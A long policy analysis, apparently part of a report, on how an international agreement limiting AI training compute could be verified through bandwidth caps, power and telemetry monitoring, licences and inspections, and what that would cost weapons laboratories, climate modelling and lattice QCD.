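The laboratories say they want larger machines for better physics, large sets of runs for measuring uncertainty and training AI, and finer 3D resolution (LLNL, 2025). Rob Neely, who directs weapons computing at Livermore, adds that simulations on El Capitan can include manufacturing flaws and environmental conditions (Nextgov, *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows*, 2025).

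The main reason for doubt is that for three decades the laboratories assessed the stockpile every year on machines slower than El Capitan and never asked for a return to explosive testing. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded in 2006 that plutonium cores in most warhead types should last at least a century, though it later urged more research on ageing. NNSA credits El Capitan with "timely insights" for the 2025 assessment but doesn't say whether any conclusion changed.

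Past success is weaker evidence for the future because the warheads keep changing. But the laboratories could limit those changes by copying original parts closely, or increase a weapon's margin instead of calculating it more precisely. El Capitan seems useful for the annual assessment, but the public record doesn't show that it is necessary.

Simulation also helps to design new weapons. A Sandia team cut the time to build a computer model of the W93, a planned submarine warhead, from six months to six weeks. The 2027 budget request includes $499 million for "rapid and advanced capabilities", more than three times what those activities received in the regular 2026 budget. The programme is to prepare two new designs for advanced ground testing in 2027. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* describes the programme as part of an expansion of work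 on new nuclear weapons. NNSA told the Senate that it will no longer be defined only by scientific stewardship and will focus on producing weapons.

A cost estimate should separate maintaining existing weapons from designing new ones, because the US government would count slower design work as a loss, while supporters of disarmament would count it as a benefit.

### The conflict with an agreement on AI

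The argument that classified computers would block an agreement has three premises:

- A nuclear-armed state won't accept slower links in its weapons computers.
- It won't let foreign inspectors see what those computers do.
- The same computers could train a large AI model.

If all three are true, an agreement has to leave these machines unmonitored, provide a way to verify their use without revealing the work, or go ahead without the nuclear-armed states. The third premise is the easiest to confirm, because El Capitan could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about 18 hours. Its owners also want to use AI, and the 2027 request includes dedicated AI computing for classified work and $70 million for a secure AI system at another laboratory.

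### Slower links and the return of testing

A government would certainly resist a limit on its weapons computers, but like a climate centre, it could keep its largest simulations on ordinary processors and accept higher energy bills and longer waits. Los Alamos runs Crossroads, a $115 million machine with ordinary processors, which a limit on AI chips wouldn't affect. Livermore's large codes also began on such machines before programmers adapted them to GPUs over the past decade. Some AI risk would remain, since Fugaku's ordinary processors could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days.

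Officials would probably reply that weaker simulation makes explosive tests more likely. When El Capitan came into service, Jill Hruby, then head of NNSA, called its computing power "the heart of science-based stockpile stewardship", according to ITPro's *El Capitan powers up, becomes fastest supercomputer in the world*.

The reply carries more weight now that the US is considering tests again. In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear weapons testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses the confusion over whether he meant explosions or missile flights. In March 2026 a State Department official told senators that the government had made no decision on a testing programme, and he didn't rule out underground explosions (Reuters, in Newsmax's *State Dept*, 2026).

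So far the pressure to test is political. Energy Secretary Chris Wright testified in May 2026 that the US had no technical need for explosive tests but that the president might have other reasons, according to the Russian state news agency TASS (*US still has no technical need for explosive nuclear testing*). A pod limit on El Capitan could give supporters of testing the technical argument they lack. Experts quoted in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expect that other countries would follow an American test and use the chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge, so a strict limit could do harm far beyond computing.

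### Inspectors and classified work

Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, each country let the other's inspectors visit its missile bases and count warheads under covers that hid their design. An inspector who checked the programs and data on a weapons supercomputer, however, could learn how a weapon works.

Trust has also declined. The last New START inspections were in 2020, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The US accuses Russia and China of secret low-yield tests, and both countries deny this. *ZDA načrtujejo obnovitev jedrskih poskusov* (2026), a Slovenian version of an AFP report, describes a US official's claim that China carried out an underground explosion in June 2020. The Center for Strategic and International Studies found no convincing evidence of one, and the international test-ban organisation said it had detected no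 event consistent with a nuclear test.

On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to learn how to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the accusations against China. An AI training run would be harder to detect than a small nuclear test because it produces no shock wave, and its heat and power use could look much like those of a weapons simulation.

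The premise about inspectors therefore seems sound for a machine already doing classified work, but it is weaker for a new one. El Capitan spent months on unclassified work first, and inspectors could have counted its chips then without seeing any secrets.

### What an agreement could do

An agreement without the nuclear-armed states would achieve little, because two of them have most of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the US had about 75% of it in early 2025 and China 15%.

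Inspectors could try to verify how a classified machine is used without reading its programs. For example, meters could record how busy the chips' low-precision arithmetic units are, since AI training uses them heavily while conventional simulations mostly need 64-bit arithmetic. But NNSA's own AI projects would also look like training, and a detailed record might reveal when weapons designers were running large calculations.

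A permanent change to the chips would leak less information. Restricting El Capitan's chips to 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic would cut their top speed for training to an eighth. At the same utilisation, 10²⁴ operations would take six days and 10²⁶ would take 20 months. Conventional weapons codes would lose little, but the laboratories would have to do most of their AI work elsewhere. Inspectors would need to confirm the change before the machine began classified work.

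The remaining option is to accept a gap in monitoring but limit its size. Each nuclear-armed state could have a fixed allowance of chips for classified work, which inspectors would count before the chips entered the secure building. Afterwards, they could use the building's power supply as a rough check. El Capitan's published efficiency implies that it draws about 30 MW on the TOP500 test, so a state that secretly tripled the machine's size with similar chips would need about 60 MW more. More efficient chips would weaken this check over time.

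A capped allowance for unmonitored computing looks more realistic than full inspection, but its size would be hard to negotiate. The US would want at least enough for El Capitan, about 45,000 H100-equivalents. An equal allowance would let China run an unmonitored machine with more than five times the 8,000 H100-equivalents that LineShine is known to have.

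## Whether any threshold separates training from other uses

An ideal threshold would make prohibited training about a hundred times slower without affecting other uses. Bandwidth could distinguish ordinary training from text inference, because their traffic can differ by a factor of 1.5 million, but image services, simulations and training methods that communicate less fall between the two and overlap with each other. Other tests, such as arithmetic precision or chip type, have different weaknesses. Any test can fail by stopping or flagging permitted work (a false alarm) or by letting prohibited training through (a miss).

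### Gradients against tokens

After each training step, the pods combine their gradients, the adjustments that each has calculated for the model's parameters. Scher and Thiergart estimate this traffic for Llama 3.1 405B, with one copy of the model in each pod of 128 H100s:

1. The model has 405 billion gradients, one per parameter. At 2 bytes each, they come to about 810 GB (Scher and Thiergart give 812 GB).
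2. In every step, each pod sends its own gradients and receives the average of everyone's, so 812 GB crosses its boundary in each direction.
3. A step takes 6.2 seconds, which makes the rate 131 GB/s each way.

The step time of 6.2 seconds looks right. Each pod processes 131,072 tokens per step, so at six operations per parameter per token, the chips would run at 41% of their peak. That is within the 38% to 43% range that Lucid Computing cites for Meta's actual run.

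Serving the same model takes 85 KB/s of incoming text per pod, about 1.5 million times less than training it. Nearly all of the difference comes from the gradients, since the training text needs only 45 KB/s.

The ratio of training bandwidth to inference bandwidth is smaller for newer models and chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider DeepSeek R1, whose gradients take up 1.34 TB. Sending them once per training step of about 10 seconds requires 134 GB/s, almost the same as for Llama. But 72 current GPUs can serve R1 fast enough to need 1.4 MB/s for text, which lowers the ratio to about 90,000.

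### The 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured traffic between the nodes of their prototype, which had two nodes with two GPUs each. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model or a small mixture-of-experts model produced 2 to 3 GB/s, though one of their charts shows about 1 GB/s. Text inference averaged about 10 KB/s and image generation peaked near 700 KB/s, both below their proposed limit of 1 MB/s.

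The paper describes image traffic as roughly an order of magnitude below training traffic, but by its own figures the difference is a factor of about 3,000 to 4,000. However, it also suggests an alert for any node that sends more than 2 GB in an hour. A service that generated images continuously at 700 KB/s would send 2.5 GB in that time and trigger the alert.

A test on four GPUs with small models is weak evidence about a commercial cluster. The monitor was also ordinary software on the operator's own machines, so a dishonest operator could easily falsify its readings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test any use of the chips outside AI, such as weather simulation, the example they give. Their result therefore supports a gap between two kinds of AI work but does not show how scientific computing compares.

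### All the workloads on one scale

Training methods that require less communication narrow the gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that such methods could cut Llama's requirement to 13.1 MB/s. The table compares this figure with those for the other workloads and with the two pod limits. The science rows show what a program would need to run at full speed across several pods.

| Workload or limit | Pod | Each way, per pod | Per chip |
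|---|---|---|---|
| Text inference, Llama 3.1 405B | 128 H100s | 85 KB/s | 0.7 KB/s |
| **128-chip pod limit** | 128 H100s | 125 KB/s | 1 KB/s |
| Text inference, DeepSeek R1 | 72 current GPUs | 1.4 MB/s | 20 KB/s |
| Low-communication training, Llama 3.1 405B | 128 H100s | 13.1 MB/s | 0.1 MB/s |
| Image-heavy serving | 72 GB200s | 30–60 MB/s | 0.4–0.8 MB/s |
| **Rack pod limit** | 72 GB200s | 125 MB/s | 1.7 MB/s |
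| Hydrodynamics, 98 billion cells, one-second step | 128 MI300As | 0.2 GB/s | 1.6 MB/s |
| Climate model, 1.25 km grid | 128 GH200s | 0.8–3.8 GB/s | 6–30 MB/s |
| Molecular dynamics, 23 million atoms | 128 H100s | about 27 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s |
| Ordinary training, Llama 3.1 405B | 128 H100s | 131 GB/s | 1 GB/s |
| Lattice QCD | 128 GPUs | 690 GB/s | 5.4 GB/s |

The molecular dynamics figure assumes that a pod sends the coordinates of 450,000 atoms, or 5.4 MB, in every step of 200 microseconds.

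The per-chip column allows only a rough comparison between pods of different sizes. Serving traffic grows proportionally with the number of chips, and halo traffic grows with the surface area of the pod's block. The gradients stay the same size in a larger pod, although it may finish each step sooner.

Image-heavy serving needs more bandwidth than low-communication training, even if correcting the rack's speed halves Lucid Computing's figure to 15 to 30 MB/s. The same was true in the prototype, where image generation reached 350 KB/s per GPU. No single bandwidth limit can therefore allow all commercial inference and also stop a developer who adapts the training method. Scher and Thiergart foresaw a problem with images and video, and suggested restricting most pods to text and monitoring the others more closely.

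A text-only limit is more promising, but the gap between what inference and training need is smaller than the table seems to show. To slow training a hundredfold, the limit must be a hundred times lower than the bandwidth training needs. The 128-chip pod limit of 125 KB/s is low enough, because low-communication training needs 13.1 MB/s, which is 105 times as much. If a regulator raised the limit to 1.4 MB/s so that current GPUs could serve R1 at full speed, this training would slow only about ninefold. Compressing the text would help, because the operator could then accept a lower limit.

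Most tightly coupled science falls between image serving and ordinary training in the bandwidth it needs, but lattice QCD needs about five times as much as training. A limit of 3.8 GB/s would let the climate model run at nearly full speed if its transfers overlapped with computing, but would slow unmodified training about 34-fold and lattice QCD about 180-fold. Because that limit is 290 times what low-communication training needs, it would stop only developers who made no effort to adapt.

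### Training that needs little bandwidth

Some training is hard to tell from inference by its bandwidth use, because most of its computing is inference. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and training then makes the successful kinds of answer more likely. Producing the answers is inference, and it can take most of the computing. DeepSeek used this method to turn V3 into the reasoning model R1, so failing to catch it could matter a great deal.

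The slowdown formula from the chapter on method gives a rough estimate of the effect. If weight updates take 10% of a run's time and a limit makes them 100 times slower, the run takes about 11 times as long. If they take 1% of the time, the run takes about twice as long.

A limit can still hinder such a run, because the pods that produce answers need the updated weights. At 1 Mb/s, the weights would arrive so slowly that those pods would use a badly outdated model, unless the operator could use the occasional fast connection meant for loading models. Inspectors would then have to check what passed through that connection.

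Fine-tuning only a few weights also produces little traffic. Training 0.1% of Llama's weights would reduce the gradients to 0.8 GB per step, or 131 MB/s, almost exactly what the rack pod limit permits. Many fine-tuning jobs fit inside one pod and send no gradients across its boundary. Letting these jobs through is a failure only if the agreement prohibits them, and a regulator might allow them because they adapt an existing model.

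Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave both methods for later study and warn that limits may not work against them. Scher and Thiergart raise the possibility that developers will one day spend most of their training budget on generating data with existing models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. If that happens, setting the bandwidth limit more carefully won't help much.

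### Memory per pod

Lucid Computing also wants to limit each pod's memory. Serving a model takes half a byte to one byte per parameter, plus the cache, while training it takes 8 to 16 bytes per parameter. Training a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the size the rack is meant to serve, would take 480 to 960 TB, the memory of 36 to 71 racks, so traffic within the model would have to cross the slow links.

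The test misses smaller models. The 13.5 TB in one rack is enough to train a model with 0.8 to 1.7 trillion parameters, but Apertus, the Swiss model whose training exceeded the MIRI draft's limit sixfold, has only 70 billion. To keep such a model from fitting, a regulator would have to limit pods to less than 560 GB, the memory of seven H100s, which is too little for DeepSeek V4 Pro even for inference. The training time gives some protection, since one GB200 rack would need more than a year to repeat the training of Apertus, but an operator willing to wait could still do it.

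How often a memory limit wrongly caught scientific computing would depend on the field. Molecular dynamics needs so little memory that a limit would hardly affect it. The 1.25 km climate model ran on chips with 197 TB of memory in total, and the most ambitious lattice QCD plans need more memory than a pod has. A memory limit would therefore stop some of the largest simulations while allowing a model like Apertus to be trained.

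### Chip type

The simplest rule would apply only to AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues say that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, and conclude that rules for them could have minimal effects outside AI. Export controls, such as the US rule of 2022, already separate these chips from others.

The percentage is a poor measure of the effect on science because the total includes the chips in all phones and washing machines. A rule based on chip type would wrongly flag almost all work on El Capitan, JUPITER, Alps and Frontier. It would work better for unusual hardware such as Anton.

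The rule would also miss training on gaming GPUs. O'Gara and colleagues report that some customers have bought large numbers of them and connected them for AI training, in breach of Nvidia's terms. Extending the rule to gaming GPUs would fix this but would subject many more owners to it.

Scher and Thiergart suggest developing chips that can only do inference. If such chips existed, companies could serve models on large, fast clusters of them with much less risk. The chips would not help scientists, whose programs need the general-purpose arithmetic that makes a chip useful for training.

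### Machines with ordinary processors

A rule could also exempt every machine that has no accelerators. Such a machine is slow at training for its size and cost, so this is probably the safest exemption for most university clusters and weather centres. But it would also exempt Fugaku and LineShine, which are large enough for prohibited training runs.

A ceiling on computing capacity would deal with those two machines. At 35% utilisation, a machine with the capacity of 100 H100s would take about 11 months to perform 10²⁴ operations. Matching that capacity would take about 7,200 of Fugaku's processors, a large machine by university standards. The ceiling would need to apply to the combined capacity of an owner's machines, because otherwise a state could build several machines just below it.

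This exemption does not help scientists who have already moved their programs to GPUs. For them, the false-alarm rate is the same as under the chip rule.

### Patterns in traffic and power

Two programs can send the same amount of data in different ways. In a climate model's halo exchange, each pod sends data only to a few fixed neighbours, while training combines numbers from every pod. An inspector who could see which pods exchanged data, and when, might recognise a climate model without reading its code.

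The number of neighbours each pod communicates with isn't enough to separate training from other uses. A common all-reduce method passes data around a ring, so each pod communicates with only two others, much like in a simulation cut into slabs. Spectral weather models send data from every pod to every other. Timing would help, but only if traffic were sampled often enough. Sarbakysh and Moskvin sampled it every 15 seconds, which turned the bursts of training into a flat line at around 2 GB/s. A pod running the 1.25 km climate model, with at least 14 exchanges per second, would look the same on that monitor, with a flat line at 0.8 to 3.8 GB/s.

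Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a program to classify work from nine built-in chip measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. It was right 98.2% of the time on undisguised work, and it learned to recognise the communication typical of training on several GPUs. On kinds of work it had not been trained on, its accuracy was 97.6%, which is probably the better guide for an unfamiliar physics code.

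The classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the non-training samples as training. If the same rate held on El Capitan, about 1,400 of its 45,000 chips would be wrongly flagged at any moment. The errors would probably cluster in a few programs, which might be flagged every time they ran. Rahman and Tajdari's data include only 65 runs of scientific computing, such as Fourier transforms and simulations of many interacting bodies. The 3.06% also covers inference, graphics and idle chips, so the rate for a full climate or weapons code could be quite different.

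An operator can't use software to change an outside sensor's readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and took ten million readings a second. Five-second recordings were enough to separate training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the weight update, when the chip mostly waits for memory. Fine-tuning only a few weights causes a shorter dip, so it is harder to spot.

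The 25 examples of other computing were an idle chip and small routines such as sorting, a Fourier transform or a sparse matrix multiplication, each repeated in a loop. A real simulation switches between many such routines. It may also have quiet phases limited by memory speed, and nobody knows yet how often the classifier would misclassify them as weight updates.

A single meter for the whole building would be easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, look for the rhythm of training steps, which make power rise and fall about once a second. In their simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute periods without a large run. That rate would mean about three false alarms a day at each site, so inspectors would need to combine results over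 longer periods.

The false-alarm rate is for inference. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that any load with a similar cycle would set off the detector, and simulations run in regular steps. At full speed, the 1.25 km climate model completes about 14 steps a second, well above the detector's search range of 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. But a part of the program that ran only every 10 to 40 steps would fall within that range. The rack pod limit could also cause a false alarm by slowing the model down. With five exchanges per step, each step would take a little over two seconds, which would bring the model's main cycle into the range.

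To reduce such errors, Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code. The inspectors would record the readings while an approved program ran and later check that the readings still matched. A weather service that runs the same model every day could easily use this method, but it would suit a university poorly because researchers there constantly change their programs, and each new pattern of readings might need another inspection.

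### Arithmetic precision

A regulator could use the difference in precision between simulations and AI training to classify either machines or jobs.

Exempting machines that are fast at 64-bit arithmetic would be a mistake, because many of them, including El Capitan, are also fast at 16-bit arithmetic. The rule would also produce more false alarms with each generation of AI chips, because scientists who bought the newest chips would look more like AI companies, whatever they ran. An H100 is about 29 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64. The ratio is about 62 for a GB200, 120 for a Rubin and 1,800 for a GB300.

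A better test is to measure how much low-precision arithmetic each job does, as suggested earlier for classified machines. Rahman and Tajdari point out that Nvidia's data-centre software can already record how busy a chip's tensor cores are. These units do most low-precision arithmetic, but on some chips they can also do 64-bit work, so the counter would have to distinguish the two.

A meter that flags low-precision arithmetic would raise false alarms about scientists who use it to save time. Lattice QCD solvers do much of their work in single precision or below, and some groups train AI weather models on entire supercomputers. Emulation would cause more false alarms, because software can reproduce a 64-bit multiplication by splitting each number into several short pieces, multiplying the pieces on the low-precision units and adding the results. This works best for large matrix multiplications,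 which many simulations don't need. But as chipmakers remove 64-bit circuits, more physics codes may use emulation, and the meter would then record heavy low-precision work during an ordinary physics calculation.

A miss would require training at higher precision, which is possible but slow.

### Combining bandwidth with precision

Ordinary training of a large model needs both fast links and fast low-precision arithmetic. Serving a model needs the arithmetic but can manage with slow links between pods, while a conventional climate model needs fast links but can do without 16-bit arithmetic. A rule could therefore allow pods connected by slow links to use any precision and require pods connected by fast links to keep their low-precision units switched off.

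This would allow far more science than a bandwidth limit alone and would give little help to someone training a language model on a modest cluster. It would still block AI weather models that need many pods for training, emulated 64-bit arithmetic across pods, and projects that mix simulation with AI in a single job. It also would not prevent training on a machine as large as El Capitan, which could perform 10²⁴ operations in six days with 32-bit arithmetic.

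On a GB300, a rule that allowed only 64-bit arithmetic on fast links would separate training from scientific computing much more cleanly, because it would slow training to less than a thousandth of its normal speed. But a GB300 is so slow at 64 bits that few scientists would want to use it that way.

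## Exemptions, licences and shared facilities

An agreement could let some users keep fast links by licensing single machines, opening the links for fixed periods, inspecting whole clusters permanently or building a shared international centre. Users would need such an exemption mainly when their simulations don't fit in one pod. By the estimate below, climate and lattice QCD groups would need about 110,000 H100-equivalents. If these were joined in one cluster and seized, they could perform the 10²⁴ operations of a prohibited training run in about seven hours, compared with eight days for a separate cluster of 4,096 chips.

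### A licence for one machine

The US has licensed exports of fast computers for decades, and a regulator could adapt its procedure to pods. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses* describes how it worked in the early 2000s:

1. The exporter applies and states the machine's speed, counting any system it will extend. A buyer with a system rated at 69,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) who adds 140,000 has to declare 209,000.
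2. The application lists everyone who will use the machine from elsewhere and whether they can run their own programs.
3. The buyer signs a security plan. If the buyer is a university or a military body, or the machine is especially fast, the buyer's government usually has to certify the plan too.
4. For the fastest machines, the exporter reports the shipment by the end of the following month.

Most of a licence's safeguards are in its security plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Sample of a "Standard" Security Safeguard Plan (SSP)* allows the buyer to run only approved work and forbids upgrading the machine without permission. Security staff monitor the machine round the clock, delete programs that break the licence and keep two years of usage logs. US officials may inspect at short notice and analyse any program. The sample lists no penalty beyond deleting the program and cutting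 off the user, though export law has separate penalties. Under a pod limit, inspectors who controlled the links could also set them back to the slow speed.

Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people and costs perhaps $500,000 a year. That is 0.4% of the annual hardware cost of El Capitan but two-thirds of that of a single GB200 rack, so licences suit large machines better than small ones. A licence adds no breakout time, because the owner has a fast cluster from the first day.

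### The weather Cray in New Delhi

In the mid-1980s India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. US officials worried that India would use it to design nuclear weapons or that the technology would reach the Soviet Union. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, the $15 million machine could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while less powerful computers took more than 150. The two governments were deadlocked over safeguards for a year. Washington wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, both of which India considered a breach of its sovereignty. By December 1986 the US had apparently dropped both demands.

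The governments signed in October 1987, during a serious drought, and India settled for a less powerful model than it had wanted (Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). A minister confirmed in the Rajya Sabha (1988), India's upper house, that the contract with the manufacturer, Cray, was in place by August 1988. The whole process took well over two years.

The safeguards on the Indian weather service's Cray supercomputer seem to have worked. The machine stayed under direct US security until 1994, according to *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996). In 1992, Indian newspapers complained that the weather service had turned away engineers who needed the machine for work on a combat aircraft and missiles. Cray cited those complaints as proof that the safeguards worked. The company had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the complaints are still fairly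 good evidence that the refusals happened, because they came from newspapers that opposed them.

A second sale, of a $10 million Cray to the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, failed, according to Auerbach (1993), reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021). India withdrew in December 1992 after US agencies had argued for two years over how to prevent weapons work on the machine. By then India had spent the same amount developing its own computer, the Param, whose latest model was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray. India could use the Param in its nuclear programme without restrictions, and it sold others to universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against such exports, still called the outcome a vindication because the US itself hadn't supplied the machine. But in 1996 another American company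 shipped a supercomputer to the same institute, according to The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998).

A weather service is about the easiest case for a licence because it has one main program and a short list of users. A university is harder to supervise because it has hundreds of users who keep changing their code. The US never settled how to supervise a university in Bangalore.

### What later licences missed

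During the 1990s the US relied increasingly on speed thresholds, below which exporters needed no licence. After it raised them in 1996, exporters sent unlicensed machines to China and Russia, including 17 that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, according to the congressional audit agency GAO (1998). Higher thresholds also exempted more machines from needing a security plan. The Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes a machine that officials first refused to license because US staff couldn't enter the site, then approved once computers below 7,000 MTOPS no longer needed a plan.

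Inspections after delivery were limited. GAO's 1999 report *Export Controls* counted 104 completed visits, all favourable, and 286 exports that nobody had yet checked, nearly two-thirds of them to China. An unfinished check had found that two computers might have gone to a military user. GAO had also pointed out the year before that the visits confirmed where a computer was but not how it was being used.

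Scientific purposes can also serve as a cover story. Russia's atomic energy ministry said it wanted American supercomputers for environmental modelling, but its minister later admitted that one would help to "confirm the reliability" of the nuclear arsenal, according to the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *U.S. Says "No" to Supercomputers for Russia's Nuclear Weapon Labs*. In 1992, supporters of selling a Cray supercomputer to China's weather service argued for the sale on humanitarian grounds, while the Pentagon objected (Los Angeles Times, 1992). A US House Select Committee later judged that China had used high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, though the weather service's machine may not have been among them.

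Clusters eventually made the computer export controls easy to evade. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the controls ineffective because they applied to individual machines, and a buyer could link many uncontrolled ones. The Pentagon concluded that buyers could easily get around the speed limits by late 1999, and proposed protecting military software instead (Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001)). The threshold for countries like Russia and China rose from 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 to 190,000 in January 2002. The US Export Administration Regulations still require security plans for some computer exports.

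Small-order exemptions for AI chips have the same problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a US rule of January 2025, combined limits on chip exports with licence exceptions and pre-approved data centres. In May 2025 the US government announced that it would withdraw the rule. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) says that small orders of up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year needed no licence. At 35% utilisation, 1,700 H100s perform 10²⁴ operations in 20 days. As with the ceiling suggested for machines with ordinary processors, a regulator would have to count all of an owner's exempt chips together.

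### Timed full-speed windows

Scher and Thiergart suggest the shortest kind of window, a fast connection opened about once every 48 hours to load models and data. The operator would declare what it wanted to transfer, and inspectors would switch the link to full speed and then back. If the operator sent something else, the inspectors could refuse the next window.

Such short windows look fairly safe. Llama's 812 GB of gradients could cross a 400 Gb/s port in 16 seconds, but at 6.2 seconds per step, the pods would complete nearly 28,000 training steps between windows. The research that Scher and Thiergart cite had good results with exchanges every 500 steps for a very small model and somewhat worse results for a larger one. Copies trained separately for 28,000 steps would probably drift too far apart to combine well, though better methods could change this.

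A large simulation needs the fast link while it computes, so its windows would have to be much longer. At a centre like NERSC, jobs too big for one pod use roughly 40% to 56% of the machine time, and the links would have to be fast for about that share of the time. A machine with 10,000 H100-equivalents performs 10²⁴ operations in a little over three days, so four prohibited runs would fit in a two-week window. Inspectors would therefore have to watch the jobs in a long window as closely as those on a permanently fast cluster, and would save work only while the links were slow.

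Weather forecasting is better suited to scheduled windows. If the links opened for two hours a day, the same machine would need 40 days of windows to perform 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors could compare each day's run with the previous day's. A climate group, however, might wait weeks for its turn.

Scher and Thiergart expect the equipment to cost little, but inspectors and physical security would add to the cost. They also acknowledge that an owner could easily reverse such limits after leaving an agreement. If inspectors kept the parts needed for the fast setting, as suggested earlier, this would add breakout time only while the links were slow. A state planning to break the agreement would therefore wait for an open window, when the links were already fast.

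### Permanently monitored clusters

Under the MIRI draft, a cluster's owner relies on their government to declare it rather than applying for an exemption. The cluster's links may stay fast unless the coalition's technical body restricts them. Article VII lets that body limit bandwidth and latency, both between chips and between chips and the data centre's network, to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training, so a climate centre would have no guarantee of full speed. Scher and colleagues would let large data centres stay under private ownership, and owners of small clusters that had to move could use their chips remotely. Inspectors must have physical access, which could require every cluster to be within 12 hours' travel of an airport with scheduled international flights. Moving chips requires 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval, and inspectors may watch the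 move.

Article VII requires continuous on-site verification. The technical body chooses the methods, which may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. It may also ask operators to declare their workloads and then rerun some of them, or require equipment that can disable chips remotely. If the body decides that these methods don't give enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off. This is probably the most worrying clause for a climate centre, because the centre might have to shut down its machine if inspectors couldn't classify a legitimate program.

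The draft otherwise leaves plenty of room for science. It doesn't require approval for each simulation. Article VIII permits and encourages AI research on specific applications, including climate modelling, materials and drug discovery, provided the research doesn't advance general capabilities.

If one country suspects another of a breach, the accused must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, and the country must then open the site within 24 hours. Each country faces at most 20 of these inspections a year. After finding a violation, the council can demand more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which may include sabotage, seizure and military strikes. The council would begin with only the US and China and decide by consensus, so either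 could veto a challenge inspection of its own site, although both would also run independent verification programmes.

Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector present at all times would take about ten people, or $2.5 million a year at $250,000 each, including travel and housing. For a cluster of 4,096 H100s, which costs about $40 million a year in hardware and electricity, inspection would add 6%. The council's members would pay for the technical body, so poorer countries wouldn't have to fund its staff. After the first 120 days of consolidation, ordinary simulations should face little delay unless the technical body restricted their links. Breakout time would still be short, since the violator would already have a working cluster and would only need to expel the inspectors.

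Owners may object that monitoring exposes secrets. Climate and lattice QCD groups have few secrets because they publish their methods and much of their code. A company simulating a new engine or drug has more to lose if inspectors rerun its jobs. The draft offers sensitive sites more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners, which may satisfy companies but probably not weapons laboratories.

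### Military machines

The nuclear treaties offer a model for leaving military work out. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), but the treaty doesn't prohibit every military use of nuclear material. A submarine reactor, for example, is allowed. Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, sets the procedure for taking material out of inspection for such a use:

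1. The state tells the agency about the activity. It confirms that it won't make nuclear explosives from the material and that no earlier promise restricts the material to peaceful use.
2. The two agree on the period or circumstances in which inspections stop.
3. The state keeps the agency informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material.
4. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

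The agency consents only to the timing, reporting and similar arrangements. It does not approve the military activity or learn anything classified about it.

An AI agreement could copy this by letting a state withdraw a declared number of chips from inspection, much like the capped allowance suggested earlier for weapons laboratories. But fuel sealed in a submarine reactor is hard to divert without taking the submarine out of service, while a chip can switch from weapons simulation to AI training and back in minutes without leaving a visible trace. The clause also has almost no track record. It dates from the early 1970s, and the first serious attempts to apply it are the IAEA's recent talks with Australia and Brazil, which are both planning nuclear submarines.

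Scher and colleagues cite INFCIRC/153's confidentiality rule but don't adopt its paragraph 14. They expect some militaries and intelligence agencies to want no monitoring, but would still require verification that those sites do no dangerous AI work. This is safer than adopting paragraph 14 but much harder to negotiate.

### How many chips science would need

The 1.25 km climate projections described earlier use 24,576 chips for almost half a year, the equivalent of 12,000 chips all year. For lattice QCD, the table assumes that an H100 sustains 4 TFLOP/s, twice the speed of the older GPUs. The number of projects is a guess at what the leading groups might want.

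| Work | Projects | H100-equivalents in use all year |
|---|---|---|
| Climate projections at 1.25 km | five sets a year | 60,000 |
| Lattice QCD, 96³×192 sites | five new ensembles a year | 17,000 |
| Lattice QCD for B mesons | one ensemble over ten years | 34,000 |
| **Total** | | **111,000** |

The total is about two-thirds to three-quarters of the combined capacity of the large public machines already in use, so the request isn't extravagant. The total excludes jobs that fit in a pod and all weapons work.

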